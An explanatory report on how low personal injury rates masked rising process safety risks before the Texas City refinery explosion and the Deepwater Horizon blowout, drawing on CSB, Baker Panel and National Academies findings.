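# Falling injury rates before the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters

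## What injury rates count and what process safety covers

On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. On April 20, 2010, a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well) killed 11 people and injured 17 on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Company managers had praised both workplaces for their low injury rates and took those rates as a sign that the larger dangers were also under control.

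Much of the vocabulary for discussing the two accidents comes from the official inquiries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents but has no power to regulate. Its *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) covers Texas City, and its *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) covers the Deepwater Horizon. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) separately examined how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries. Most writers call it the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former secretary of state James A. Baker III.

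### Two kinds of safety

Personal safety, or occupational safety, is the prevention of accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions. Process safety is the prevention of leaks, fires, explosions and blowouts from equipment that holds hazardous material or energy. If a corroded pipe splits and the gas inside ignites, the accident can kill many people at once, including some outside the plant. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling drew the same distinction. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that the two differ in the type of hazard. A leak of scalding steam that burns a single worker is therefore still a process safety accident.

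The Baker Panel observes that protections against a fall or a crushed hand are few and simple, and that the worker at risk has at least nominal control over most of them. Examples are a machine guard, a harness and training to spot the hazard. A refinery unit, by contrast, depends on many safeguards that no single worker can see or control. These include physical devices, such as alarms and relief valves, as well as procedures, training and supervision. This report calls any of them a barrier, meaning any device, procedure or check intended to stop a hazard from becoming an accident.

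Engineers often picture the barriers as slices of Swiss cheese in a row, each with holes in it. An accident happens only when the holes line up. A barrier can therefore be out of order for months without anyone getting hurt, because the others are still working.

A loss of containment is an unplanned escape of material from the pipe, vessel or well meant to hold it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Gas that leaks from a valve and blows away before it reaches a flame is both, and it does not appear in the injury log.

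### How the injury rate works

American employers must log work-related injuries and illnesses above a certain severity, roughly those that need more than first aid. The recordable injury rate sets the number of logged cases against the hours that people worked:

recordable injury rate = (recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is about the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 2,000 hours each, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 workers per year. At a site with 2,000 workers, each working 2,000 hours, the total is 4,000,000 hours. If 20 of them have recordable injuries, the rate is 20 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 1.0.

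The rate ignores severity, so a cut that needs stitches and an amputation each add one case. The CSB notes that it also excludes fatalities, which BP's refining business reported separately. If fatalities were counted, an explosion that killed 15 people at the site in the example would add 15 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 0.75, to the year's rate, the same as 15 badly sprained ankles. An event that injures nobody adds nothing, even if it nearly destroys the plant.

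A narrower measure counts only lost-time injuries, those that keep a worker off the job for at least a day. BP called these "days away from work cases". Companies elsewhere often state the rate per million hours instead of per 200,000, which makes it five times as high for the same record, so figures from different countries need converting before they are compared. Knox (1990), writing after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in the North Sea, complained that the count depends partly on personal attitude, because one injured worker stays at home the next day while a more conscientious one with the same injury comes in and is not counted.

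### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety managers also sort their measures by timing. A lagging indicator counts things that have already gone wrong, such as injuries or leaks. A leading indicator measures whether people are maintaining safeguards, such as the share of inspections done on time. Both kinds of indicator can be used for either personal or process safety, so there are four combinations.

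| | Lagging | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Recordable injury rate | Share of workplace safety audits done on time |
| Process safety | Number of losses of containment | Share of pressure-vessel inspections done on time |

The distinction between personal and process safety is easy to confuse with the one between leading and lagging measures. Hopkins points out that the Baker Panel confused them when it blamed BP for relying on lagging measures. He argues that the problem with BP's count of days away from work was that it measured personal safety, not that it was a lagging measure. The panel itself went on to recommend a lagging measure based on fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries. Hopkins's correction seems right, and it matters in practice. A company that thought the problem was timing might replace its injury rate with a leading indicator of personal safety,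 such as the number of ladder inspections, and would know no more about its pipework than before.

Leading indicators can also be misleading, because a plant can complete every inspection on schedule even when much of its equipment fails the tests. Hopkins therefore wants companies to count failed tests as well as completed ones.

### Why managers trusted the injury rate

Managers had good reasons to track injuries. The law required them to collect the numbers. Because the injury rate adjusts for hours worked, they could use it to compare large and small sites, and BP and its competitors had used it for years to benchmark themselves against one another. The Baker Panel found that the United States had well-recognized lagging indicators for personal safety but not for process safety, so a refinery manager could compare the plant's injury rate with those of its peers but had no equivalent figure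 for process safety.

Injuries are also frequent enough to show a trend. A rate is meaningful only if there are enough events to count, and Hopkins describes how this depends on scale. Deaths at work are common enough across a whole industry to give a yearly rate, but a single site may go many years without one. A site manager therefore has to measure something that happens more often, and injuries were the obvious choice.

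Personal safety hazards also caused most of the deaths. According to the Baker Panel, driving accounted for 70 percent of deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003. Starting with vehicles was therefore the most direct way to save lives. BP did so, and the panel expressly declined to criticize it for that. The panel instead criticized BP for letting personal safety crowd out nearly everything else. According to the CSB, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rarer and larger accidents. A site with a low rate therefore pleased head office and was also less likely to be inspected.

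### The accident triangle

None of these reasons shows that injury rates indicate anything about explosions. To argue that they do, managers could cite an older idea, the accident triangle. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, set it out in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, did a similar analysis of about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury he found about 10 minor injuries and 30 accidents that only damaged property, and from interviews he estimated a further 600 near misses. The numbers form a triangle when drawn with the rare serious cases at the top and the common trivial ones at the base.

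Many people concluded from the triangle that cutting minor accidents would cut major ones in proportion. By Heinrich's ratio, a company with 290 minor injuries should expect 10 major ones. If it halves its minor injuries to 145, it should expect five.

The ratios alone do not support this. They describe a pool of accidents at one moment and don't show what happens to the top of the triangle when somebody removes part of the base. If a refinery fits better handrails, minor falls become rarer, and so do the few falls that break a neck. But a corroded pipe is as likely to burst as before. Fewer falls would imply fewer explosions only if the two had the same causes, which neither Heinrich's nor Bird's counting established. Heinrich's figure was for *similar* accidents. According to Hopkins, the safety researcher Andrew Hale argued in 2001 that many commentators had misread the triangle as implying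 that minor accidents are precursors to major ones.

A better argument for the rule than the ratios is that a company that is careful about ladders may also be careful about pipes, because the same people run both programs with the same habits. The Baker Panel accepted part of this argument. It believed that most accidents of either kind result from defective management systems. But it also held that a plant can have an effective system for personal safety without having one for process safety, since the work involved is different, and it found that injury rates had not predicted process safety performance at BP's five refineries. A later section examines data on how closely the two are related in practice.

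### Warnings before 2005

For years before Texas City, specialists had disputed the inference that a low injury rate means good process safety. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and a leading writer on process accidents, wrote in 2001 that a low lost-time rate gives no indication that process safety is under control, because most accidents are simple mechanical ones such as falls. The CSB quotes him on this, along with his remark that many of the companies in his case studies had very low lost-time rates and had become complacent because of them. Kletz wrote again in 2003 that the lost-time rate "is not a measure of process safety".

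Hopkins had made this argument in a book, *Lessons from Longford* (2000), about an explosion on September 25, 1998, at a gas plant at Longford in the Australian state of Victoria. The plant was run by Esso, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon. The explosion killed two men, injured eight and cut off the state's gas for about two weeks. Hopkins had been an expert witness at the official inquiry, according to a University of Aberdeen notice for a talk he gave there, also titled *Lessons from Longford*.

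Smith (1997), describing Esso's safety program a year before the Longford explosion, reported that the company's employees had worked nearly 13 million hours over almost five years without a lost-time injury. The figure is plausible because Esso had more than 1,200 employees, and 1,200 people working 2,000 hours a year would reach 12 million hours in five years. But it covers the whole company, including 18 offshore platforms, not just Longford.

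According to the Victorian coroner's finding, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, pumps that circulated warm oil through the plant stopped, and a heat exchanger that normally ran at around 100°C went without heat for about four hours. It may have cooled to as low as −48°C, and steel that cold is brittle. When operators restarted the warm oil, the sudden change in temperature cracked the exchanger. A cloud of hydrocarbon vapor drifted about 170 meters to a set of gas-fired heaters and ignited. Harnesses and gloves could not have protected workers from this. The judge who later sentenced Esso for safety offenses found that employees and supervisors had been "entirely unaware of the deadly danger".

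In a later summary of his account, *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, Hopkins (2003) described two ways in which the attention to lost-time injuries helped cause the explosion. The first involved maintenance. Esso gave priority to repairs that affected safety, but its staff judged this by asking whether a fault might cause a slip, trip or fall. A broken control valve posed no such risk, so it went unrepaired for two weeks, even though it was very important to the plant. Operators had to work a bypass valve by hand instead, and a mistake with that valve began the accident.

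Staff also used the incident reporting system only for events that had injured someone or might have done so, not for upsets in the process itself. A month before the explosion, the warm oil had stopped flowing and ice had formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. This was a near miss for nearly the same accident. Nobody reported it, so nobody investigated it, and the operators never received the training that would have told them not to restart the oil.

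Longford is one case, and the injury rate was one cause among several. To save money, Esso had also moved its engineers off the site in 1992 and put off a systematic hazard study of the plant. Hopkins concedes that any claim about what would have happened otherwise is partly speculative. Kletz warned only that a low injury rate gives no information about process safety. If Hopkins is right, the effort to keep the rate low at Longford also made process safety worse, by steering repairs and reports toward the wrong hazards.

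Britain's Health and Safety Executive also warned BP directly, after investigating accidents in 2000 at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. It concluded in a 2003 report that BP needed separate measures for process safety because, in the CSB's summary, personal safety figures do not reliably indicate the risk of a major accident. At the time, the injury rate was still the only safety measure in the bonus formula at Texas City.

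## Texas City: injuries fell while leaks rose

The Texas City refinery was BP's largest. It covered 1,200 acres southeast of Houston, employed about 1,800 BP workers and made about 2.5 percent of the gasoline sold in the United States. BP took it over in 1999, when it merged with the American oil company Amoco. Afterward, BP's auditors and managers repeatedly described the site's injury record as good and improving. Meanwhile, the refinery leaked more often, and its staff fell behind on the safety corrections they had promised.

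### Two records from one refinery

The table compares the injury record, as people inside BP described it at the time, with three measures of process safety. The Baker Panel obtained the leak and inspection counts from BP, and the CSB took the rest from BP's internal documents. Action items are the corrections that follow from an audit, hazard study or accident investigation.

| Year | Injury record | Losses of containment | Process safety action items closed | Overdue inspections |
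|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | — | — | — | 8,050 |
| 2001 | — | — | — | 2,297 |
| 2002 | Excellent (internal study) | 399 | 95% | 2,105 |
| 2003 | Strong (internal audit) | 493 | — | 1,641 |
| 2004 | "Best ever" rate (site managers, July) | 607 | 79% | 1,788 |

Losses of containment at Texas City rose by 52 percent in two years, from about 1.1 a day to 1.7. Of BP's four other American refineries, Toledo had the most in 2005, with 99, and the next highest had 17. Texas City was much bigger and more complicated than Toledo, which explains some of the gap between them but not the rise at Texas City.

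The leak figures count reported incidents, so a drive to report more leaks would raise them even if the pipes stayed the same. They are also much higher than those in BP's 2002 study, which counted just over 80 hydrocarbon releases for 2000 and 2001 together, or about 40 a year. Leaks can hardly have increased tenfold by 2002, so the two counts must have used different rules about what to include.

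But measures that did not depend on anyone's willingness to report leaks also looked bad. Mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is ready to run, fell between 2002 and 2004. By then an industry benchmark ranked Texas City last among 29 Gulf Coast refineries and 79th of 82 in the country. In August 2004 the site's process safety manager told colleagues that process accidents there had caused $136 million in losses so far that year, more than 90 percent of the total for all BP refineries.

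The inspection backlog fell by 78 percent between 2000 and 2004, mostly in the first year. Managers could have seen this as a real sign of progress in process safety, and it is harder to reconcile with a steady decline. But the trend differed by type of equipment. From 2003 to 2004, the number of relief valves overdue for inspection fell from 565 to 263, while overdue pressure vessels rose from 548 to 696 and overdue storage tanks from 9 to 342.

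Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. In March a furnace pipe ruptured and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. An inspector had recommended examining the pipe in 2003, but nobody did. Workers found it thinning near the end of a maintenance shutdown, but the unit restarted without a repair. In May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower. In September hot water and steam burned three workers, killing two, when they opened a pipe they believed was isolated. The CSB classifies the March and September accidents as process safety failures and the fall as a personal safety failure.

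The managers reported the "best ever" injury rate in July, four months after a major fire and two months after a death. Their claim could still have been correct. According to the CSB, BP's version of the recordable rate, unlike OSHA's, included deaths but counted each one the same as any other injury.

### How the injury rate steered decisions

BP gave its refineries considerable freedom and controlled them largely through performance contracts, which set targets for senior managers and affected their pay. Through 2005, the contracts for refining executives measured safety by injuries and vehicle accidents. The only safety measure in the contract of the head of refining and marketing was the rate of days-away-from-work cases. The Texas City manager's 2005 contract covered recordable injuries, severe vehicle accidents, oil spills of more than one barrel and greenhouse gas emissions. The Baker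 Panel thought only the oil spill measure was even arguably connected to process safety.

All BP employees at the refinery also took part in a bonus plan. Cost measures made up 50 percent of the bonus and safety measures 10 percent. For 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, so a manager who put off paying for a study of relief valves lost nothing on the safety portion and might gain on the cost portion.

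The bonus plan had previously rewarded closing process safety action items, but BP dropped that measure in 2003. The site's closure rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90 percent. The process safety manager noted that the decline had followed the change. The timing suggests that the change contributed but does not prove it, since the refinery was also short of staff and money in those years. By the end of 2004, the site had completed only 33 percent of the corrections arising from its own accidents and near misses. BP put action items back into the Texas City bonus plan in 2005, the year of the explosion.

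The emphasis on injuries also determined how people spent their time. Since 1997 the refinery had run a program in which observers watched colleagues work and pointed out unsafe behavior. Managers expanded it in 2004, and observers filed 48,000 reports that year, about 130 a day. The CSB found that these observations did not typically cover process safety. The process safety group had a manager and four coordinators, who led every hazard analysis and oversaw the 1,500 to 2,000 changes that the refinery made to its equipment and procedures each year.

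The observation program suited the problem managers had in mind. In 2001 they had attributed 90 percent of the site's injuries to unsafe acts. A worker watching a colleague can easily notice a missing glove or an unclipped harness, but has no way of noticing that an alarm inside a drum has stopped working.

In July 2004 the site's managers told the visiting head of refining and marketing that their wider strategy was to save capital by relying, where possible, on people following procedures instead of buying new equipment. They acknowledged that this would leave staff to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". Engineers generally regard procedures as the least reliable kind of barrier, because they depend on a person making the right decision at the right time.

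Executives in London received less detail about process safety than the refinery's own staff had. BP combined the figures from its refineries as it passed them up the company, so the totals could hide a bad trend at one site. In 2003 the company's central safety staff told a committee of the board that they would begin tracking losses of containment and overdue inspections. According to the Baker Panel, their report the next year included neither, giving injury rates for personal safety and, for equipment, only the numbers of major and potentially major incidents. Another report to BP's chief executive, covering 2004, described "real advancements" in safety across refining and marketing without mentioning the three accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

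### Warnings from inside the company

A new director took charge of BP's businesses in the area in 2002 and found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline". He ordered a study. BP had the results almost three years before the explosion and shared them with executives in London. The reviewers reported serious concern about a major accident, citing about 80 hydrocarbon releases, late inspections and unreliable instruments. In the same document, they judged the site's personal safety performance excellent.

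BP's vice president for refining responded by asking how the site had got "into such a poor state". A second review later in 2002 blamed a decade of reduced maintenance. Between 1992 and 1999, under Amoco and then BP, annual maintenance spending at Texas City had fallen by 41 percent. In 1999 BP ordered its refineries to cut their cash costs by a further 25 percent, and Texas City came close to doing so. The head of another BP refinery considered the target unsafe and refused to make the full cut.

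The 2002 study recommended $235 million of extra maintenance spending, mostly for tanks, docks and utilities. It did not propose a sum for the process units, where the worst accidents would later happen. Two months after asking his question, the vice president warned refinery heads that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and managers at Texas City cut spending again. Maintenance spending did rise by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Late in 2004, a year in which the refinery made more than $1 billion in profit, executives asked for another 25 percent cut in the 2005 budget. The site's head objected and got less than half of the money restored.

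These cuts had begun under Amoco for financial reasons, not because injury rates were low, but the low rates probably made them look safer than they were. Executives could reduce maintenance for years while the safety figure they watched most closely improved.

Managers at the refinery recognized the danger but kept treating it as a problem of individual behavior. They responded to deaths at the site earlier in 2004 with programs to enforce compliance and discipline people who broke rules on purpose. In November they gathered all the site's supervisors and showed them photographs of the 23 workers who had died there since 1974, along with a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The actions they proposed were still mostly about getting workers to follow rules.

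The site's head also hired the Telos Group, a consulting firm, to find out what employees thought about safety. Its consultants surveyed 1,080 people and interviewed 112, and in January 2005 they reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The consultants suggested that this was because injuries affected how managers were judged in their current posting, whereas the results of neglected equipment might appear later, when somebody else was in charge. The refinery had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003.

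On February 20, 2005, the site's safety manager wrote in an email that they believed the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger happening". The site's 2005 safety plan, dated March 15, eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". This was a modest forecast, because the refinery had averaged one death about every 16 months, with 23 in 30 years. The February email was the more specific warning, because its writer was thinking of a catastrophe rather than another single death.

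Senior executives had seen much of this evidence. In February 2005 two BP vice presidents visited Houston, where the refinery's managers showed them the main Telos findings and told them about the three deaths, the poor record of completing action items and the state of the equipment. Yet on March 17 the site's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". He also thanked them for work that had led the vice president for refining to raise everyone's bonus.

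The most direct evidence that the injury rate affected a decision comes from BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining. According to the CSB, this executive said that BP's leadership had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This is one person's account, but it is hard to dismiss, because the executive was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing explanation. Nobody can know whether an intervention would have dealt with a faulty level gauge in one of the site's 29 refining units.

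### The explosion

The accident happened in the isomerization unit, which made ingredients for high-octane gasoline. In one section, a 170-foot distillation tower separated a flammable liquid, similar to gasoline, into lighter and heavier parts. Normally, liquid filled only the bottom few feet of the tower, with vapor rising above it, so the main level gauge covered just a five-foot band within the bottom nine feet.

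Workers had shut this section down for a month of maintenance and were about to restart it. Amoco had found that accidents were ten times as likely during startup as during normal running. Operators had reported that the level gauge was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair because it would not fit into the schedule. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. On March 22 a supervisor told technicians to stop testing alarms because there was no time, then initialed a form listing the tests as complete.

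The night crew began filling the tower at about 2:15 a.m. on March 23. At 3:09 an alarm sounded when the liquid reached 7.6 feet. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but did not. The operator stopped filling when the gauge read 99 percent of its range, or just under 9 feet, but the liquid was actually at about 13 feet.

The day crew resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. and soon lit the furnace that heated the tower. The operator at the control board had understood that he was not to send the heavier liquid to storage, so he kept the outlet valve shut. For about three hours liquid flowed in and almost none flowed out. The experienced supervisor on the shift left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and no qualified person took over. CSB investigators later calculated how high the liquid was while the control room display showed an almost normal level:

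| Time | Level on the display | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge measured the upward push of the liquid on a submerged cylinder. Once liquid covered the cylinder, adding more did not change the push, but heating the liquid reduced it, because hot liquid is less dense. The reading therefore fell slowly as the tower filled, and the operators expected a slow decline during heating. Their display showed the flow into the unit and the flow out on separate pages, so the mismatch was not obvious.

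At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose. The crew thought the bottom of the tower was overheating, so they vented some gas and turned down the furnace. The board operator was also uneasy that no heavy liquid was leaving, so he began to open the outlet valve, and liquid started to flow out at 12:59. Draining the tower was the right correction, but it came too late and briefly made matters worse. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the cold liquid coming in, so the contents of the tower heated rapidly, expanded and began to boil.

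At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that was supposed to carry only vapor. The pipe ran 148 feet down the outside of the tower to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in it raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 pounds per square inch to about 64. The valves were set to open at between 40 and 42, and they opened as intended. The refinery had been working through its backlog of relief valve inspections, but the backlog figures did not include the instruments that failed.

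The valves stayed open for six minutes and released about 51,900 gallons into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects material from relief valves. The drum and the tall stack on top of it could hold about 22,800 gallons. The stack opened into the air instead of leading to a flare, which would have burned the vapor safely. The original system dated from the 1950s, and Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment in 1997. BP engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

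Some of the liquid drained into a sewer. The rest filled the drum and stack and shot about 20 feet above the top of the stack before falling to the ground. It evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud of flammable vapor. The drum's high-level alarm did not sound in time to warn anyone. A diesel pickup truck was idling about 25 feet from the drum, and its engine raced as it drew in the vapor. The truck most likely produced the spark that set off the explosion at 1:20 p.m.

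All 15 people who died were contractors in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. Twelve of them were in one trailer that held 20 people. They were supporting maintenance on a neighboring unit and had no part in the start-up. BP's safety review required managers to confirm that people not involved in a start-up had left the area before the unit restarted. Nobody carried it out because the coordinator responsible did not know it applied.

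The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) adds that contract workers had just returned to the trailers from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record. Nothing suggests that the praise was undeserved. Working carefully had protected the contractors from the hazards of their own jobs, but it could not protect them from a tower that other people were overfilling nearby.

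### Near misses that nobody counted

Much of what went wrong on March 23 had happened before. The unit's computers held records of 19 start-ups of the tower, from April 2000 through the fatal one. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. During two start-ups after the beginning of 2003, the pressure rose high enough that the relief valves probably opened and sent vapor to the blowdown drum. Managers treated none of the earlier start-ups as abnormal, and nobody investigated them.

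The operators overfilled the tower to protect the furnace. The tower's level swung sharply during start-up, and if it dropped too low, the furnace could lose its flow and be damaged. The written instructions were to fill the tower until the gauge read 50 percent, but the operators had learned from experience to go higher. The CSB found no sign that they understood the danger of too much liquid, which BP's procedures and safe operating limits did not explain. Each time they overfilled the tower without harm, the practice must have seemed safer.

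BP had software that recorded when a unit went outside its operating limits and could send reports to managers, but nobody had switched on the reporting function. The limits for this unit also did not include a maximum level for the tower. BP could have counted high-level events by doing little more than setting that maximum and turning on the reports.

The CSB found eight serious incidents involving the blowdown drum between 1994 and 2004. Two caused fires, and six released vapor that formed a cloud at or near ground level. In the first, in February 1994, a faulty gauge misled operators, who overfilled another tower in the same unit until its relief valves opened. A release much like the one in the disaster happened seven months before it, in August 2004, when liquid filled a similar drum in a different unit and came out of the top of the stack. That drum's high-level alarm also failed,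 but a gas detector went off, workers sprayed the area with water and shut the unit down, and nothing ignited.

Of the eight incidents at the isomerization unit, three do not appear in any BP database, and staff reported the other five as environmental releases. The CSB's fullest account says BP investigated only two as safety incidents, though elsewhere its report says three or none. By any of these counts, BP missed the chance to learn from most of the incidents. Classing a vapor cloud as an environmental release leads people to ask how much escaped and whether to notify a state agency, but not whether a truck parked there could have ignited it.

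Workers also kept information from managers out of fear. The 2005 safety plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. Employees told the Telos consultants that they felt blamed when they were hurt. After the furnace fire in March 2004, BP's own investigators concluded that incentives at the refinery might encourage people to hide mistakes. A bonus that depended on the injury rate gave workers another reason to keep quiet, since one person's report could reduce everyone's pay.

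The injury rate may therefore have been improving partly because people reported fewer injuries. After the explosion, BP's investigators, quoted by the Baker Panel, found no direct evidence of deliberate under-reporting, although they said the reward system could have reduced reporting. The safety plan seems to contradict them, but it refers to "incidents", which may have meant near misses and leaks more than injuries. The size of any effect is unknown. If fear also discouraged people from reporting leaks, the true number of losses of containment in 2004 was higher than 607.

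## Deepwater Horizon: a rig praised for its injury record

BP owned the Texas City refinery and ran it with its own managers and staff. Responsibility for the Deepwater Horizon was more divided. Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig, and its crew did the drilling and maintained the equipment. BP was the operator of the Macondo well, about 50 miles off the Louisiana coast. It designed the well, decided how the crew should drill and close it, and kept its own supervisors, known as well site leaders, on board. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) lists several other contractors that BP hired. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement, and one of its subsidiaries supplied the mudloggers, who monitored data from the well.

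The rig's injury record was therefore largely Transocean's. BP also had an interest in the record, because BP counted contractors' injuries in its Gulf of Mexico statistics and reviewed the safety performance of the rigs it hired.

### Seven years without a lost-time injury

Accounts of the accident often mention that the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury. The figure has an official source in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012), slides that the agency's staff presented at a public hearing in Houston. According to the slides, BP and Transocean executives were on the rig at the time of the accident to celebrate "7 years of zero lost time incidents". The staff labeled these findings preliminary and cited no document for the number. In its 2016 report, the CSB described the visit slightly differently, saying that the executives had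 come to help celebrate the rig's excellent recordable injury rate and to share lessons from an injury on another rig.

Seven years without an injury that kept someone off the next shift would be unusual. If 100 people worked 12-hour shifts on the rig every day, they would work about 3 million hours in that time. Transocean's company-wide rate for such injuries was 0.39 in the first ten months of 2009. Assuming that this is per 200,000 hours, a typical Transocean rig would have had about six in seven years. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a count of zero, so the crew probably either worked more safely than their colleagues elsewhere or reported fewer of their injuries.

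Some evidence suggests that workers were reluctant to report. Transocean required everyone on its rigs to fill out a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen a colleague do. In March 2010 consultants from Lloyd's Register, a British firm that inspects ships and rigs, reviewed safety on the Deepwater Horizon. Crew members told the consultants that they feared discipline if a card showed them breaking a rule, and that the daily quota produced pointless cards. One worker told the CSB that he had seen people fired over a bad card. This does not show that anyone hid an injury, and a lost-time injury is hard to hide offshore.

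The rig's record was also much better than that of its owner, Transocean. By October 2009 the company had missed all five of its safety targets for the year, including its target of no deaths. Four workers had died. The Deepwater Horizon was an obvious place for executives to visit if they wanted to praise good work.

### How the well blew out

Drillers control a well mainly with the weight of drilling mud, a dense fluid that fills the hole and pushes back against the oil and gas in the surrounding rock. The mud also fills the riser, a wide pipe that connects the well to the rig. If the mud does not push hard enough, oil or gas enters the well, which drillers call a kick. A crew that notices a kick early can usually control it. In an emergency, the crew can use the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed that can close around the drill pipe or, as a last resort, cut through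 the pipe and seal the well.

On April 20, 2010, the crew was preparing to leave the Macondo well so that a production facility could extract the oil later. They had to remove much of the heavy mud and rely on cement at the bottom to keep the oil and gas in.

The cement did not seal the well. Halliburton had pumped a light, foamed cement followed by a heavier one. The National Academies concluded that the heavy cement probably sank into the foam and left a weak mixture where the strongest material was needed. Valves near the bottom of the well had also probably failed to close, and nobody acted on the evidence of this. BP did not run a cement bond log, which measures how well cement has stuck to the pipe, although the well's design would have stopped the instrument from reaching the lowest section.

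The crew did run a negative pressure test, which checks whether the cement will hold once the mud is gone. They replaced some of the mud with seawater and closed the blowout preventer, so the mud above it no longer pressed down on the well. If the cement was sound, nothing should flow in and the pressure should not build up. It did build up, which meant the well was leaking.

BP and Transocean had not written down what result would count as a pass. The plan that BP sent to the rig on April 16 did not mention the test, and written instructions arrived through a contractor on the afternoon of April 20. The crew ran the test several times in different ways. Pressure in the drill pipe did not match pressure in the kill line, a narrower pipe that also led to the well. The CSB thinks that spacer, a fluid used to keep the mud and seawater apart, had probably blocked the kill line. BP and Transocean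 staff explained away the pressure with a theory they had no evidence for, and decided that the cement had passed. The National Academies think the crew would probably have discovered the leak if they had tried to bleed off the pressure in the drill pipe at the end of the test. The rig was also sending data to shore, but nobody there had the job of checking the result before work continued.

The crew then pumped more seawater into the well. As the column of fluid became lighter, oil and gas flowed in past the cement. Over the next 50 minutes or more, the crew missed several signs of the flow. They were doing other work at the same time and believed the test had ruled out a leak. They realized what was happening only at 9:40 p.m., when mud came out of the riser onto the rig.

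The crew closed the blowout preventer, and one part of it sealed the space around the drill pipe, but gas was already above the seal. The riser's contents erupted onto the rig two or three minutes after oil and gas entered the riser. The crew had set the piping to send overflow to an onboard tank that separates gas from mud, instead of over the side. The flow overwhelmed the tank, gas escaped in four places, and something ignited it.

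An automatic system should then have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well. It had two control units, one as a backup, and both had wiring faults. According to the CSB, one was useless because its battery had drained, and the other probably worked only because another dead battery happened to cancel out its fault. The blades closed, but the pipe had buckled to one side and they did not cut all the way through. The National Academies thought the blades more likely closed two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered them. They added that even a perfect cut would probably not have prevented the first explosions or the deaths, since the gas was already past the blades. Such a cut could have kept the rig from sinking and greatly reduced the oil spill. The spill lasted 87 days, and a court put it at about 4 million barrels.

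The blowout preventer's failure thus explains much of the environmental disaster but probably not the 11 deaths. To prevent the deaths, the crew needed to recognize a failed test or notice a kick sooner. Both companies had recent evidence that crews could take too long to notice a kick.

### Two earlier kicks

| Date and rig | Operator | How the crew missed the kick | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2009, Sedco 711, North Sea | Shell | Trusted a barrier that had passed a test | Mud and gas reached the rig but did not ignite; the blowout preventer sealed the well |
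| March 8, 2010, Deepwater Horizon | BP | Neither company investigated this | About 30 minutes of undetected flow; the crew regained control |
| April 20, 2010, Deepwater Horizon | BP | Trusted cement that they thought had passed a test | More than 50 minutes of undetected flow; explosion |

Transocean owned the Sedco 711, a North Sea rig, as well as the Deepwater Horizon. The Sedco 711's crew had tested a barrier inside the well and then replaced heavy fluid with lighter fluid. The barrier failed, but the crew looked for other explanations because the test had convinced them it could not fail. Shell's investigators wrote that this faith in the test had led to "a blinkered approach". The accident led to 11 lost days of work and cost about 5.2 million euros.

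Transocean wrote a detailed notice for its North Sea rigs, dated April 14, 2010. A manager responsible for wells in the Gulf of Mexico doubted that his region needed one, but the company produced a shorter version, dated April 5, which proposed new text for its well control manual. One sentence read: "Do not be complacent because the reservoir has been isolated and inflow tested." The Deepwater Horizon's crew made almost exactly this mistake 15 days later. They never saw the notice, which went by email to a general manager who was on vacation, and neither he nor his stand-in forwarded it.

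The CSB attributes this partly to Transocean's structure, in which regional units applied company policy in their own ways. It cites earlier works that linked decentralized companies to major accidents, including Hopkins's book on the blowout, *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). BP had run its refineries in a similar way before Texas City.

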